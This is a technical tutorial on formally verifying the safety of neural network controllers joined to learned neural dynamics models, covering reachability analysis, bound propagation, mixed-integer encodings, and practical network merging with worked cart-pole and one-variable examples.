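# Composing a neural controller and a neural dynamics model into one verifiable network

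## Neural controllers, learned dynamics and what a verifier proves

A feedback controller is a rule that takes the current state of a physical system and returns the next action to apply. In robots, vehicles and power systems, engineers increasingly train a neural network as the controller, because it can represent control laws that nobody could write by hand. But nobody can tell from a network's several thousand weights whether it will keep the system safe. Neural network verification is a family of methods for proving that a statement about a network holds for every input in a given range. Most of these methods analyze a network on its own, but a controller's actions change the physical system, which then supplies the controller's next input. One way to account for this feedback is to train a second network to imitate the physical system, join it to the first, and verify the two together.

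### The closed loop

In the cart-pole, a standard example, a cart on a straight track carries a hinged pole that falls over unless the cart keeps moving to stay under it. The state x describes the system at a given moment with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The control input u is the horizontal force on the cart. Time advances in fixed steps, so the motion is a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) uses steps of 0.05 seconds for its cart-pole.

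Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its dynamics are a function F that maps the state and control input to the state one time step later. The controller network π maps the state to a control input, u = π(x). With the two connected, each state determines the next:

x_{t+1} = F(x_t, π(x_t)).

A neural controller composed with a neural dynamics model forms a closed loop. *OVERT* (2021), a paper on verifying neural control policies, defines a closed loop as a dynamical system paired with a feedback policy.

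### What a ReLU network computes

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a nonlinear function σ to every component. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write this as z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i). The most common σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits σ.

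If we fix which neurons in a ReLU network are "on" (have positive output) and which output zero, each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or replaces it with zero. The whole network is then a single affine function, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The inputs that produce a particular on-off pattern are those that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so they fill a region with flat sides. A network with finitely many neurons has finitely many patterns, so it is piecewise linear, with one affine function on each of finitely many regions.

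Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a small network with two inputs, p and q. The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, p), h₂ = max(0, q) and h₃ = max(0, −q). The second computes s₁ = max(0, h₂ − h₁ − h₃), s₂ = max(0, h₂) and s₃ = max(0, h₃), and the output is s₁ − s₂ + s₃. Where p is positive and q is larger than p, the second layer's values are q − p, q and 0, so the output is −p. Where q is positive but smaller than p, s₁ is 0 and the output is −q. The two formulas agree on the line p = q, so the function is continuous there, but its gradient changes.

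Six neurons allow 64 on-off patterns, but only seven occur in this network, and the function uses just three formulas: 0, −p and −q. Knowing in advance how few cases there are would help a verifier, but the number is hard to compute. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions is intractable, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, even for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

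The converse also holds. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), ReLU networks can represent any continuous piecewise linear function exactly. They can only approximate functions that curve.

### Learning the plant from data

Nobody needs to learn the dynamics of a cart-pole. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, derives them from mechanics in half a page. The cart's acceleration, for instance, is

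[f + m sin θ (l ω² + g cos θ)] / (M + m sin² θ),

where f is the force on the cart, M and m are the masses of cart and pole, l is the pole's length, g is gravity, θ is the angle measured from the hanging position and ω is the angular velocity. Sines, squares and a quotient all appear in it, so the plant is not piecewise linear.

For other plants, equations from first principles may be missing or may fail to capture complicated effects. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give this as the reason for learning dynamics from measurements. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, treat a quadrotor as a case where usable equations exist, and use a learned model for complex manipulation, such as a robot pushing an object across a table.

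Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) describe the training procedure in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*. They started simulated walking and swimming robots in random configurations, applied random actions, and recorded each state, the action taken and the state one step later. They trained the network to predict the change in state, because over a short step the old and new states are nearly the same and the effect of the action is hard to pick out. The predicted next state is x + f(x, u), where x is the current state, u is the action and f is the trained network. They rescaled the data so that positions and velocities counted equally, and minimized the average squared distance between the predicted and recorded changes. Less than four hours of random motion was enough for each robot. Schoellig and colleagues (2026) give essentially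 the same squared-error objective.

Nagabandi and colleagues made two checks that matter for verification. They measured the model's error on trajectories kept out of training, and they ran the model forward for many steps on its own predictions, since a small error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. They also found that random motion is quite different from the motion a working controller produces, so they collected more data with the controller running and retrained the model. A learned model is most trustworthy where its training data are dense, but the controller determines which states the loop visits.

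### The safety question

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a widely used simulation benchmark, comes with the ingredients of a safety question already in place. Each of the four state variables starts somewhere between −0.05 and 0.05. An attempt fails if the pole tips more than 12 degrees from upright or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center. (The benchmark allows only a fixed push to the left or right, while the controllers discussed here return a force of any size.) The box of starting values is an initial set X₀, and the states that count as failure form an unsafe set B. The finite-horizon safety question is then:

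For every x₀ in X₀, does x_t stay outside B at every step t = 0, 1, …, T?

The number of steps T is the horizon. At 0.05 seconds a step, T = 30 covers a second and a half.

The verification question has to cover several steps because a state can be safe even though failure is already unavoidable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. The bad decision came earlier, so checking only the next step would catch the problem too late.

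A positive answer doesn't cover what happens after step T or between steps. Behavior after step T requires a different kind of argument, such as a proof of stability. Kresse and colleagues cover the moments between steps by bounding every state the system passes through before the controller's next update. A model that predicts only the state at the next step has no such states to bound, but a neural ODE does, because it models motion in continuous time.

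### Reachable sets and over-approximations

The reachable set R_t is the set of all states the loop can be in at step t. It starts as R₀ = X₀, and applying one step of the loop to every state in R_t gives R_{t+1}. The loop is safe up to the horizon exactly when none of the sets R₀, …, R_T intersects B. Computing these sets exactly soon takes a lot of computation, since each step can split them into more pieces, so most verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set guaranteed to contain the reachable set and possibly other states. The loop is safe up to the horizon if none of the over-approximations intersects B, but an intersection is inconclusive because it may contain only states the loop can't reach.

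The small network from before shows where the surplus comes from. Let p and q each range from 1 to 2. The output is the larger of −p and −q, so it lies between −2 and −1. Bounding each neuron separately puts s₁ = max(0, q − p) between 0 and 1 and s₂ = q between 1 and 2, while s₃ is 0. The output is then s₁ − s₂, which these ranges place between −2 and 0. An output of 0 would require s₁ and s₂ to both equal 1, but s₁ is 1 only when q is 2, which makes s₂ equal 2. The bounds are loose because they treat s₁ and s₂ as independent, although both depend on q. If an output above −0.3 counted as unsafe, the network would be safe, but these interval bounds could not prove it.

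Most of the difficulty in verifying the example comes from the neuron s₁. Its input q − p runs from −1 to 1, so the neuron is on for some inputs in the box and off for others. A verifier must treat such a neuron, called unstable, as nonlinear. Every other neuron in the example stays on or stays off throughout the box, so the verifier can handle it with ordinary linear algebra.

### Proof and testing

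A sound verifier never declares an unsafe loop safe, and a complete one always reaches a verdict given enough time. Interval bounds are sound but not complete, as the example shows. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but some give up completeness for speed, so they sometimes return "unknown". Kresse and colleagues likewise point out that failing to certify a controller in a closed loop does not show that the controller is unsafe.

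In testing, a single simulated run that ends in the unsafe set is enough to prove the system unsafe. Ten thousand runs without a failure prove safety only for those ten thousand starting states, not for the infinitely many others in X₀. Liu and colleagues add that networks that do well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs, particularly those chosen by an adversary.

Liu and colleagues ask whether a single network maps every input in one set to an output in another, and they leave closed-loop safety outside their survey. When the plant is also a network, the closed-loop question takes the same form. The input is the starting state, the network is one copy of the loop per step, joined end to end, and the output must avoid the unsafe set B. Most verification of this kind uses one of three types of verifier.

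A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. For each unstable neuron, a verifier uses a variable that is either 0 or 1 to record whether the neuron is off or on. A solver then searches for a starting state that satisfies all the constraints and leads to the unsafe set. If it proves that none exists, the loop is safe.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula over arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. Here the formula encodes the condition that some starting state leads to the unsafe set, so a solution is a concrete failure, and proving that no solution exists proves safety.

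Linear bound propagation carries a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each quantity through the network. The best-known version, CROWN, works backward from the output. In the example above, linear bound propagation lowers the upper bound from 0 to −0.5, which is enough to prove the property. When the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can add branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each.

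For ReLU networks, the first two approaches can be complete, but they tend to scale poorly. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the approaches' limited use of graphics processors, on which a bound-propagation verifier can handle tens of thousands of subproblems at once. The paper is a tutorial for one such verifier, so it is not a neutral comparison.

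### The model and the machine

Whichever method produces the proof, it applies to the learned model F. If F predicts that the pole will recover in a situation where the real pole falls, a sound verifier can certify a loop that fails in practice. Extending the guarantee to the physical system requires a separate argument about model error. Schoellig and colleagues regard some error as inevitable in any model fitted to finite data, and model it as either a bounded disturbance or a probability distribution.

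With a bounded disturbance, the engineer first finds a number ε such that the real next state lies within ε of F(x, u) for every state and input in the region where the loop operates. The verifier then checks the loop x_{t+1} = F(x_t, π(x_t)) + w_t for every sequence of errors w_t no larger than ε. Chen and colleagues include such a disturbance in one of their cart-pole loops, with a limit of 0.05 on each state variable at each step. This limit is large, given that their initial set is only 0.05 radians wide in the pole's angle. They assume the limit rather than derive it from their network's accuracy.

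Deriving the error bound ε is the hard part, because training minimizes the average error over recorded points, while ε has to hold at the worst point, recorded or not. One way is to limit how fast the error can grow between data points using a Lipschitz constant, which caps how much a function's output changes per unit of change in its input. For a ReLU network, multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid constant, though often a very loose one. The real plant also needs a constant, which has to come from physics or assumption because no finite set of measurements can supply it.

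## Joining the two networks into one

When the controller π and the dynamics F are both trained networks, substituting one into the other gives a function of the state alone:

g(x) = F(x, π(x)).

The composed step network g carries out one time step of the closed loop. Every operation in g belongs to a layer of the controller π or the dynamics model F, so g is a neural network. Its output has the same components as its input, so we can feed the output back in. Joining T copies end to end gives the unrolled network g^T, defined by g¹(x) = g(x) and g^{t+1}(x) = g(g^t(x)). The state at step T is g^T(x₀), where x₀ is the initial state. If π and F are ReLU networks, g and g^T are piecewise linear, because a composition of piecewise linear functions is piecewise linear.

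A safety proof has to cover every step up to the horizon, so bounding g^T alone is not enough. The user either verifies g¹, g², …, g^T in turn or makes the unrolled network return all the states x₁, …, x_T.

### Carrying the state past the controller

The controller returns only the control input, but the dynamics network also takes the state as input, so the state needs a path around the controller. Many verifiers work on a computation graph, whose nodes are simple operations and whose edges pass results from one operation to the next. In such a graph, the path is just one more edge, called a skip connection, from the state x directly to the dynamics network F.

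The junction needs no layer of its own. Let h be the controller's last hidden layer, so that u = Vh + c, and let the first layer of F apply its ReLUs to W_x x + W_u u + b. Substituting for u gives

W_x x + W_u V h + (W_u c + b),

a single affine function of x and h. The same merging happens between one time step and the next. A controller with two hidden layers and a dynamics network with three therefore make a composed step network with five hidden layers, and thirty steps make one with 150.

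Some verifiers accept only a plain sequence of layers, with no edges that jump ahead. In that case the state has to travel through the controller's own layers, and ReLUs would normally erase its negative values. The identity

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

gets around this. Each hidden layer of the controller receives two extra neurons per state component, one for the positive part and one for the negative part, and the first layer of F subtracts them. Both parts are non-negative, so from the second hidden layer on, the ReLUs pass them through unchanged. In the first layer, though, both neurons are unstable whenever the component can have either sign. A verifier that bounds the two independently then loses the fact that their difference is exactly x.

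If the state component x is known to stay above some number ℓ, a single neuron is enough to carry it through a ReLU layer. The neuron is always on, so ReLU(x − ℓ) equals x − ℓ, and the next affine layer adds ℓ back. ℓ must be a valid lower limit at every step where the user relies on it, not only in the initial set.

If the dynamics network predicts the change in state, like the one Nagabandi and colleagues trained, the joined network also needs a path that carries the current state around the dynamics network and adds it to the predicted change.

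### Scaling, actuator limits, disturbances and cameras

A network trained on rescaled data needs its inputs rescaled the same way during verification. Suppose π takes (x − μ)/s, where μ and s are the mean and spread of each state component in the training data. Because this rescaling is affine, the user can build it into the first layer by dividing each column of the weight matrix W by the matching component of s and replacing the bias b with b − W(μ/s), where W is the original matrix. The two networks often use different constants, and the outputs of F often have their own. If the rescaling is wrong, a valid proof will apply to a different closed loop from the intended one.

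Motors and brakes have limits, so the software around a controller usually clips its output to a range such as [−a, a]. Clipping is two ReLUs:

clip(u) = −a + ReLU(u + a) − ReLU(u − a).

When u is below −a, both ReLUs output zero and the result is −a. Between −a and a, only the first ReLU is active and the result is u. Above a, both are active and the result is a. The joined network therefore stays piecewise linear, and the construction adds two neurons per component of the control input at each step.

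Disturbances enter the network as extra inputs. Chen and colleagues add one disturbance to the predicted next state and another to the measurement that the controller receives. In the unrolled network, every step needs its own disturbance input with its own range, because if all the steps shared one input, the proof would cover only disturbances that never change. For a cart-pole with one disturbance per state component, unrolling thirty steps increases the number of inputs from four to 124.

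If the controller works from a sensor reading rather than the state, a third network p can model the sensor, and the step becomes g(x) = F(x, π(p(x))). Cameras are hard to model because nobody can write down the set of all images that a camera might produce in a given state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with an image generator in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. Their controller steered a taxiing aircraft using runway images of 8 by 16 pixels. They trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each labeled with the aircraft's sideways position and heading error. Besides position and heading error, the generator took two inputs called latent variables, which accounted for differences between images taken in the same state, such as how much of a centerline dash was visible.

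Joining the generator to the controller turned a network with 128 pixel inputs into one with four inputs. Most verifiers of the time accepted only fully connected networks with piecewise linear activations, so Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator and then a smaller ReLU network to replace it. Their guarantee covers only the images that this smaller network can produce. To judge how much that leaves out, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. They handled the equations of motion separately from the network.

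### What a separate analysis loses

An analysis that treats the controller and plant separately uses a network verifier to bound the controller's output over a set of states, then passes that range to another method that bounds the plant's next state. This can make the final bound too loose, as a loop with one state variable shows. Suppose the controller outputs u = −0.5x, the next state is x⁺ = x + u, and x starts anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller's output lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so adding the two ranges puts the next state in [−1.5, 1.5]. Joining the two equations gives x⁺ = 0.5x, so the true range is [−0.5, 0.5].

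The loop halves the state at every step, but the separate analysis multiplies its range by 1.5. After three steps, the analysis gives a half-width of 3.375, while the true value is 0.125. It makes a stable loop look unstable because it ignores the correlation between state and control input. At x = 1 the controller always outputs −0.5, but the analysis also allows +0.5, which would push the state in the wrong direction. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, describe this as treating the controller as an adversary.

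There are still good reasons to keep the controller and the dynamics model separate, as Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) deliberately did in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. Their method works with any network architecture, any verifier, and any plant whose next state can be bounded, including one with a margin for model error. Being free to choose the verifier can greatly affect running time. On a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, one complete verifier took 73 seconds and another took almost 16 hours on the same controller queries. Separation also helps when the controller chooses among fixed actions, as theirs did with three. A small change in state can make the chosen action jump, which a ReLU network cannot reproduce exactly because its output is continuous. If the controller and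 dynamics model are analyzed separately, the user can instead list every action that is possible in a given region.

Julian and Kochenderfer limited the lost correlation by dividing the state space into small cells. In the linear example, cells of half-width r keep the next state within ±(0.5 + r), so using 100 equal cells lowers the bound from 1.5 to 0.51. But their car problem needed 341,523 cells with only two state variables, and the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

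A compromise is to bound the controller by functions of the state instead of by a fixed range. Jafarpour and colleagues compute affine lower and upper bounds on π(x) and combine them with the plant's derivatives, which keeps the correlation to first order without joining the networks. In the linear example the affine bounds are exact, so this recovers x⁺ = 0.5x. They tested their methods on a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

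Joining the networks makes the correlation between x and u available, but the verifier has to use a method that tracks it. A verifier that pushes an interval through each node of the joined graph still computes separate ranges for x and u, adds them, and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Li and colleagues likewise distinguish backward linear bound propagation, which keeps linear dependencies between nodes, from plain interval propagation, which doesn't.

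Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, measured the effect on the taxiing aircraft. They divided the state space into 128 by 128 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could still occupy once the reachable set had stopped changing. Analyzing the networks and the plant separately left 661 cells, while analyzing them together left 383. Keeping the correlation accounts for only part of this improvement, because the joint analysis also used more flexible shapes than boxes for the intermediate sets. Joining two time steps before converting the result back to cells reduced the count to 240.

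In that experiment the plant was a pair of known equations, not a network. Cai and colleagues first tried adding the equations to the network as one more layer and passing the result to the verifier α,β-CROWN. This failed because the equations include the tangent of the steering angle. The verifier's first, loose range for that angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is unbounded, so the bound on the next state was infinite. They had to combine an exact analysis of the network with a separate linearization of the equations instead. A ReLU dynamics network can't fail this way, since its output is finite on any bounded set of inputs.

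### Building the joined network in practice

In PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks, the composed step network is a few lines of code:

```python
class Step(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, pi, F, a):
        super().__init__()
        self.pi, self.F, self.a = pi, F, a

    def forward(self, x):
        u = self.pi(x)
        u = -self.a + relu(u + self.a) - relu(u - self.a)
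        return self.F(torch.cat([x, u], dim=1))
```

The x inside `torch.cat` is the skip connection. A second module that calls `Step` T times in a loop is the unrolled network. α,β-CROWN accepts such a module directly and converts it to a computation graph. Li and colleagues list addition, ReLU, concatenation, slicing and hardtanh (a built-in form of clipping) among the supported operations.

The verifier requires the set of inputs to be a box. If the initial set is a disc, the user can verify the smallest box around it. This is sound, but the box may include starting states outside the disc that lead to unsafe states. The user can instead prove a weaker statement over the same box: for every x₀, either x₀ lies outside the disc or the later states are safe. Li and colleagues use this kind of rewriting for stability and safety certificates, whose natural domains are rarely boxes.

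Other verifiers read networks from files in a common format, ONNX. ONNX has a function, `merge_models`, that joins two files according to a list of which outputs feed which inputs. Any input left off the list remains an input of the merged network. Connecting only the controller's u to the u input of the dynamics therefore produces a valid network but the wrong one, because it has separate state inputs for the controller and the plant instead of one shared input. If both inputs have the same name, ONNX raises an error with a message suggesting a prefix for the names in one file. Adding the prefix removes the error but leaves the two inputs independent.

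A verifier then checks F(x′, π(x)) for every pair x and x′, not only those with x′ = x. In the linear example this is x′ − 0.5x, whose range is [−1.5, 1.5], so the bounds are as loose as in the separate analysis, even with a complete verifier. A proof of safety is still valid, because the pairs include those with x′ = x, but a reported failure may involve a controller and a plant in different states. Exporting the controller so that it returns the state along with u, and connecting both outputs, fixes this. Unrolling is simpler, because g has one input and one output, though each copy needs its own prefix and duplicates the weights. Both files must also use the same versions of the ONNX format and its operators.

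Users typically state the property to verify in a second file, written in a language called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the language's first version assumed a single network with one input and one output, which is why users merged their files. The researchers object to merging because the merged file is not what runs on the machine, and because a verifier can't detect that thirty stretches of the file are copies of the same network, so it can't reuse bounds from one copy in another.

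Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, mark some of them as copies, and state equations between their inputs and outputs. The controller and the plant can then stay in separate files. One equation sets the plant's control input equal to the controller's output, and another sets the plant's state equal to the controller's state, replacing the skip connection. Support is still incomplete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that most tools at the field's annual competition in July 2026 could read most of the benchmarks in the new version and used the old version for anything they didn't recognize. For now, a merged file is safer for anyone who wants to try several verifiers.

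NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, has five classes built specifically for closed loops, but none takes a neural network as the plant. According to NNV's *Neural Network Control Systems*, the classes cover linear and nonlinear plants in continuous and discrete time, plus hybrid automata, which switch between several modes of motion. The user supplies the plant as matrices or as a function. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on another toolbox, CORA, which uses Taylor expansions. A user could write out a smooth network as a plant function, but a ReLU network has no derivative where its slope changes, so it suits that method poorly.

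Using NNV's ordinary network class instead of its closed-loop classes avoids this problem. The ordinary class accepts graphs with branches, so it can take a joined network like any other. NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* lists layers for addition, concatenation and clipping, as well as import from ONNX. The clipping layers have fixed limits, either 0 to 1 or −1 to 1, so other limits need a rescaling layer before and after the clipping layer.

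### A running example

A loop with one state variable and two ReLUs per step is small enough to solve by hand, yet it has the features that make larger loops difficult. The controller and the plant are

u = −ReLU(x) and x⁺ = ReLU(x + 2u + 1),

and the initial state x₀ = x lies anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller does nothing when the state is negative and pushes back when it is positive. Substituting for u gives the composed step network

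g(x) = ReLU(x − 2 ReLU(x) + 1).

The expression x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −x when x is positive and x when x is negative, so it is −|x| in both cases. Since |x| is at most 1, the outer ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and x₁ = 1 − |x|. This lies between 0 and 1, so the second step gives x₂ = 1 − x₁ = |x|. The state then keeps alternating between 1 − |x| and |x|, and the reachable set is [0, 1] at every step after the start.

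In graph form, x goes to the controller's neuron and, through the skip connection, to the plant's neuron. In sequential form, the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the second computes ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂). The controller's neuron, h₁, already carries the positive part of the state, so the sequential form needs only one extra neuron per step, h₂.

If we analyze the controller and the plant separately, u lies in [−1, 0], the input to the plant's ReLU lies in [−2, 2], and x₁ lies in [0, 2]. Repeating the calculation gives [0, 3] for x₂ and [0, 4] for x₃, while the true state never exceeds 1. The plant's neuron is always on for actual starting states, but its computed input range includes negative values, so it is classified as unstable. The methods that follow differ in how close they get to the true upper limit of 1 on x₁ and x₂, and in how much computation they need.

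## Encoding the loop as a mixed-integer linear program

A linear program is a list of linear equations and inequalities, often with a linear quantity to maximize or minimize. Solvers can handle many thousands of them. The affine layers of an unrolled ReLU network are already linear equations. Only the ReLUs need variables restricted to 0 or 1, which make the problem a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

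### One ReLU

Let v be the input to a ReLU and y = max(0, v) its output. Suppose v lies between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound ū, with ℓ < 0 < ū. (The bar distinguishes the upper bound from the control input u.) The graph then consists of two line segments, y = 0 for ℓ ≤ v ≤ 0 and y = v for 0 ≤ v ≤ ū.

The inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v hold on both segments. To fix y we also need an upper limit, which is y ≤ 0 on the first segment and y ≤ v on the second. A binary variable δ switches between these limits by loosening whichever one should not apply. The limit y ≤ 0 needs loosening by ū, the largest value y can take. The limit y ≤ v needs loosening by −ℓ, the most by which y can exceed v. The result is

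y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ ūδ, y ≤ v − ℓ(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}.

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ v. Together with y ≥ v, this gives y = v, so y ≥ 0 rules out negative v. The remaining inequality, y ≤ ū, holds because v is at most ū. If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ v rules out positive v. The last inequality becomes y ≤ v − ℓ, which holds because v is at least ℓ. The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the graph. At v = 0, δ can take either value, and y is 0 either way.

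Engineers call this the big-M encoding, after the usual letter for the constants. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) credits the encoding to the 2017 verifier MIPVerify and applies it to loops whose plant is a set of known equations, approximated by piecewise linear bounds. A stable neuron needs no binary variable because either y = v or y = 0 holds over its whole input range. The bounds on each neuron must be valid. If ū is too small, the constraints exclude real behavior, and the solver may report that an unsafe loop is safe.

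### The program for T steps

The full program has a separate copy of every variable for each time step:

- x₀ ∈ X₀
- u_t = π(x_t), for t = 0, …, T − 1
- s_t = F(x_t, u_t), for t = 0, …, T − 1
- x_{t+1} = s_t, for t = 0, …, T − 1
- x_T ∈ B

The first and last lines are linear inequalities if the initial set X₀ and the unsafe set B are polyhedra. The second and third lines each stand for a linear equation for each neuron's input, the ReLU constraints for its output, and an affine output layer. The fourth line links each step to the next. The constraints of both networks can use the variable x_t directly, so no extra neurons are needed to carry the state past the controller. A disturbance w_t changes the fourth line to x_{t+1} = s_t + w_t and adds bounds on w_t, but no binary variables.

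Unsafe sets often have several pieces. The cart-pole fails if the cart moves too far left or right, or if the pole tips too far either way, so B is the union of four half-spaces. Checking each half-space separately at each of thirty steps takes 120 programs. The user can instead write one larger program with extra binary variables that select the half-space and the step.

The user can instead drop the last line, x_T ∈ B, and maximize a linear function c·x_T, such as the pole's angle at step T.

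### What each answer proves

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) proves that the program is feasible exactly when some starting state in X₀ reaches the target set B at step T. The method is therefore sound and complete for a fixed horizon in exact arithmetic. The paper also proves that the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case.

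A feasible point contains a starting state, every control input and every later state. The user can check it by running the two networks from that starting state. If the run ends in B, the learned loop is unsafe.

The maximum of c·x_T shows how far the reachable set extends in direction c. Maximizing and minimizing each state variable gives the smallest box around the reachable set, and using more directions gives a tighter polytope. The polytope may still contain unreachable states, since the reachable set can be nonconvex or even disconnected.

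The solver often doesn't need to find the exact maximum. It tracks the best value found so far and a limit that no trajectory can exceed. Once that limit falls below the safety threshold, safety is proved. If the best value exceeds the threshold, the solver has found a failure.

### Why the bounds decide the difficulty

MILP solvers work by branch and bound. The solver lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This relaxation allows every real trajectory and some impossible ones, so if it is infeasible, the MILP is too. Otherwise the solver picks a δ with a fractional value, solves the relaxation again with δ = 0 and with δ = 1, and repeats this for each half. With k binaries there are up to 2^k combinations, so the running time depends on how early the relaxation rules out groups of them.

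For a single ReLU, the relaxation replaces the two line segments with the triangle whose corners are (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (ū, ū). The upper edge of the triangle is

y ≤ ū(v − ℓ)/(ū − ℓ).

When v is 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to 0.5 with bounds of ±1 and up to 50 with bounds of ±100. These false outputs feed into later layers and loosen the relaxation further. Tighter bounds shrink the triangle. If they also show that v never changes sign, the neuron is stable and needs no binary variable.

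Bound tightening computes better values of ℓ and ū before the main search. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, compared several methods. The fastest propagates intervals through the layers. A slower one minimizes and maximizes each neuron's input subject to the constraints of all earlier layers, using either the linear relaxation or the exact MILP. They trained 100 controllers, each with six layers of ten neurons, for a linear plant with four state variables. For each loop, they bounded the reachable set in one direction after four steps, with a one-hour time limit.

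| Source of the bounds | Time to compute bounds | Time to solve the MILP | Loops solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| Linear relaxation | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Linear relaxation of a stronger encoding | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Exact MILPs | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The solving times are averages over the loops that every method solved. On those loops, computing exact bounds takes more time than it saves if the user checks only one direction. But the user can reuse the bounds for other directions, and only the method with exact bounds solved all 100 loops. The stronger encoding, which splits each neuron's weighted sum into four parts, had the lowest total time.

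In a well-trained loop, the reachable set should shrink as the controller brings the state back to its target. In a three-step test by Sosnin and Tsay, only the exact bounds shrank at each step, while all the other bounds grew exponentially. Their plant was linear, so it needed no binary variables. A learned plant would add binary variables for its own unstable neurons at every step.

### Two steps of the running example

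Let r_t be the output of the controller's neuron at step t, so that u_t = −r_t. Two steps of the running example then contain four ReLUs:

r₀ = ReLU(x₀), x₁ = ReLU(x₀ − 2r₀ + 1),

r₁ = ReLU(x₁), x₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2r₁ + 1).

With x₀ in [−1, 1], plain intervals put x₂ anywhere in [0, 3], just as the separate analysis of controller and plant did.

| Neuron | Input range from intervals | Input range after tightening |
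|---|---|---|
| Controller, step 1 | [−1, 1], unstable | [−1, 1], unstable |
| Plant, step 1 | [−2, 2], unstable | [0, 1], always on |
| Controller, step 2 | [0, 2], always on | [0, 1], always on |
| Plant, step 2 | [−3, 3], unstable | [0, 1], always on |

The interval bounds leave three of the four neurons unstable, so the MILP has three binary variables. The encoding is still exact, and a solver will eventually find that the true maximum of x₂ is 1. But the first relaxation gives only an upper bound of 2, so the solver has to branch.

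We can tighten the bounds by hand. For the controller's first neuron, the relaxation consists of r₀ ≥ 0, r₀ ≥ x₀ and r₀ ≤ (x₀ + 1)/2. The third inequality gives x₀ − 2r₀ + 1 ≥ 0. Adding the first two gives 2r₀ ≥ x₀, so x₀ − 2r₀ + 1 ≤ 1. This expression is the input to the plant's first neuron. Since it lies in [0, 1], the neuron is always on and x₁ = x₀ − 2r₀ + 1. In the second step r₁ = x₁, so the input to the last neuron is 1 − x₁, which also lies in [0, 1], and that neuron is always on too.

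Only one binary variable remains. The final state is x₂ = 1 − x₁ = 2r₀ − x₀, and the same inequalities confine it to [0, 1]. If states of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the relaxation is infeasible and the solver proves safety without branching. If states of 0.8 or more are unsafe, the solver can return a failure such as x₀ = 0.9, x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.9.

### The first programs for loops of two networks

Two papers from 2018 applied this approach to loops in which a network controls a neural model of the plant. Akintunde and colleagues built a tool called NSVerify and tested it on a pendulum that a controller must hold upright by applying torque. The pendulum's equations include a sine, so the researchers trained networks to approximate the nonlinear terms and combined the networks' outputs linearly. Each time step lasts 0.05 seconds.

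Akintunde and colleagues started the pendulum near upright and checked whether its angle could exceed a small threshold after n steps. The program for one step had 1,214 constraints and 246 binary variables, and each further step added about as many again, for a total of nearly 2,000 binaries at eight steps. The commercial solver Gurobi took about 50 to 60 milliseconds for one step and between 77 and 150 seconds for eight, depending on the threshold. Eight steps cover only 0.4 seconds of motion. The encoding used one large constant M instead of separate bounds for each neuron, which probably made the programs harder to solve than necessary.

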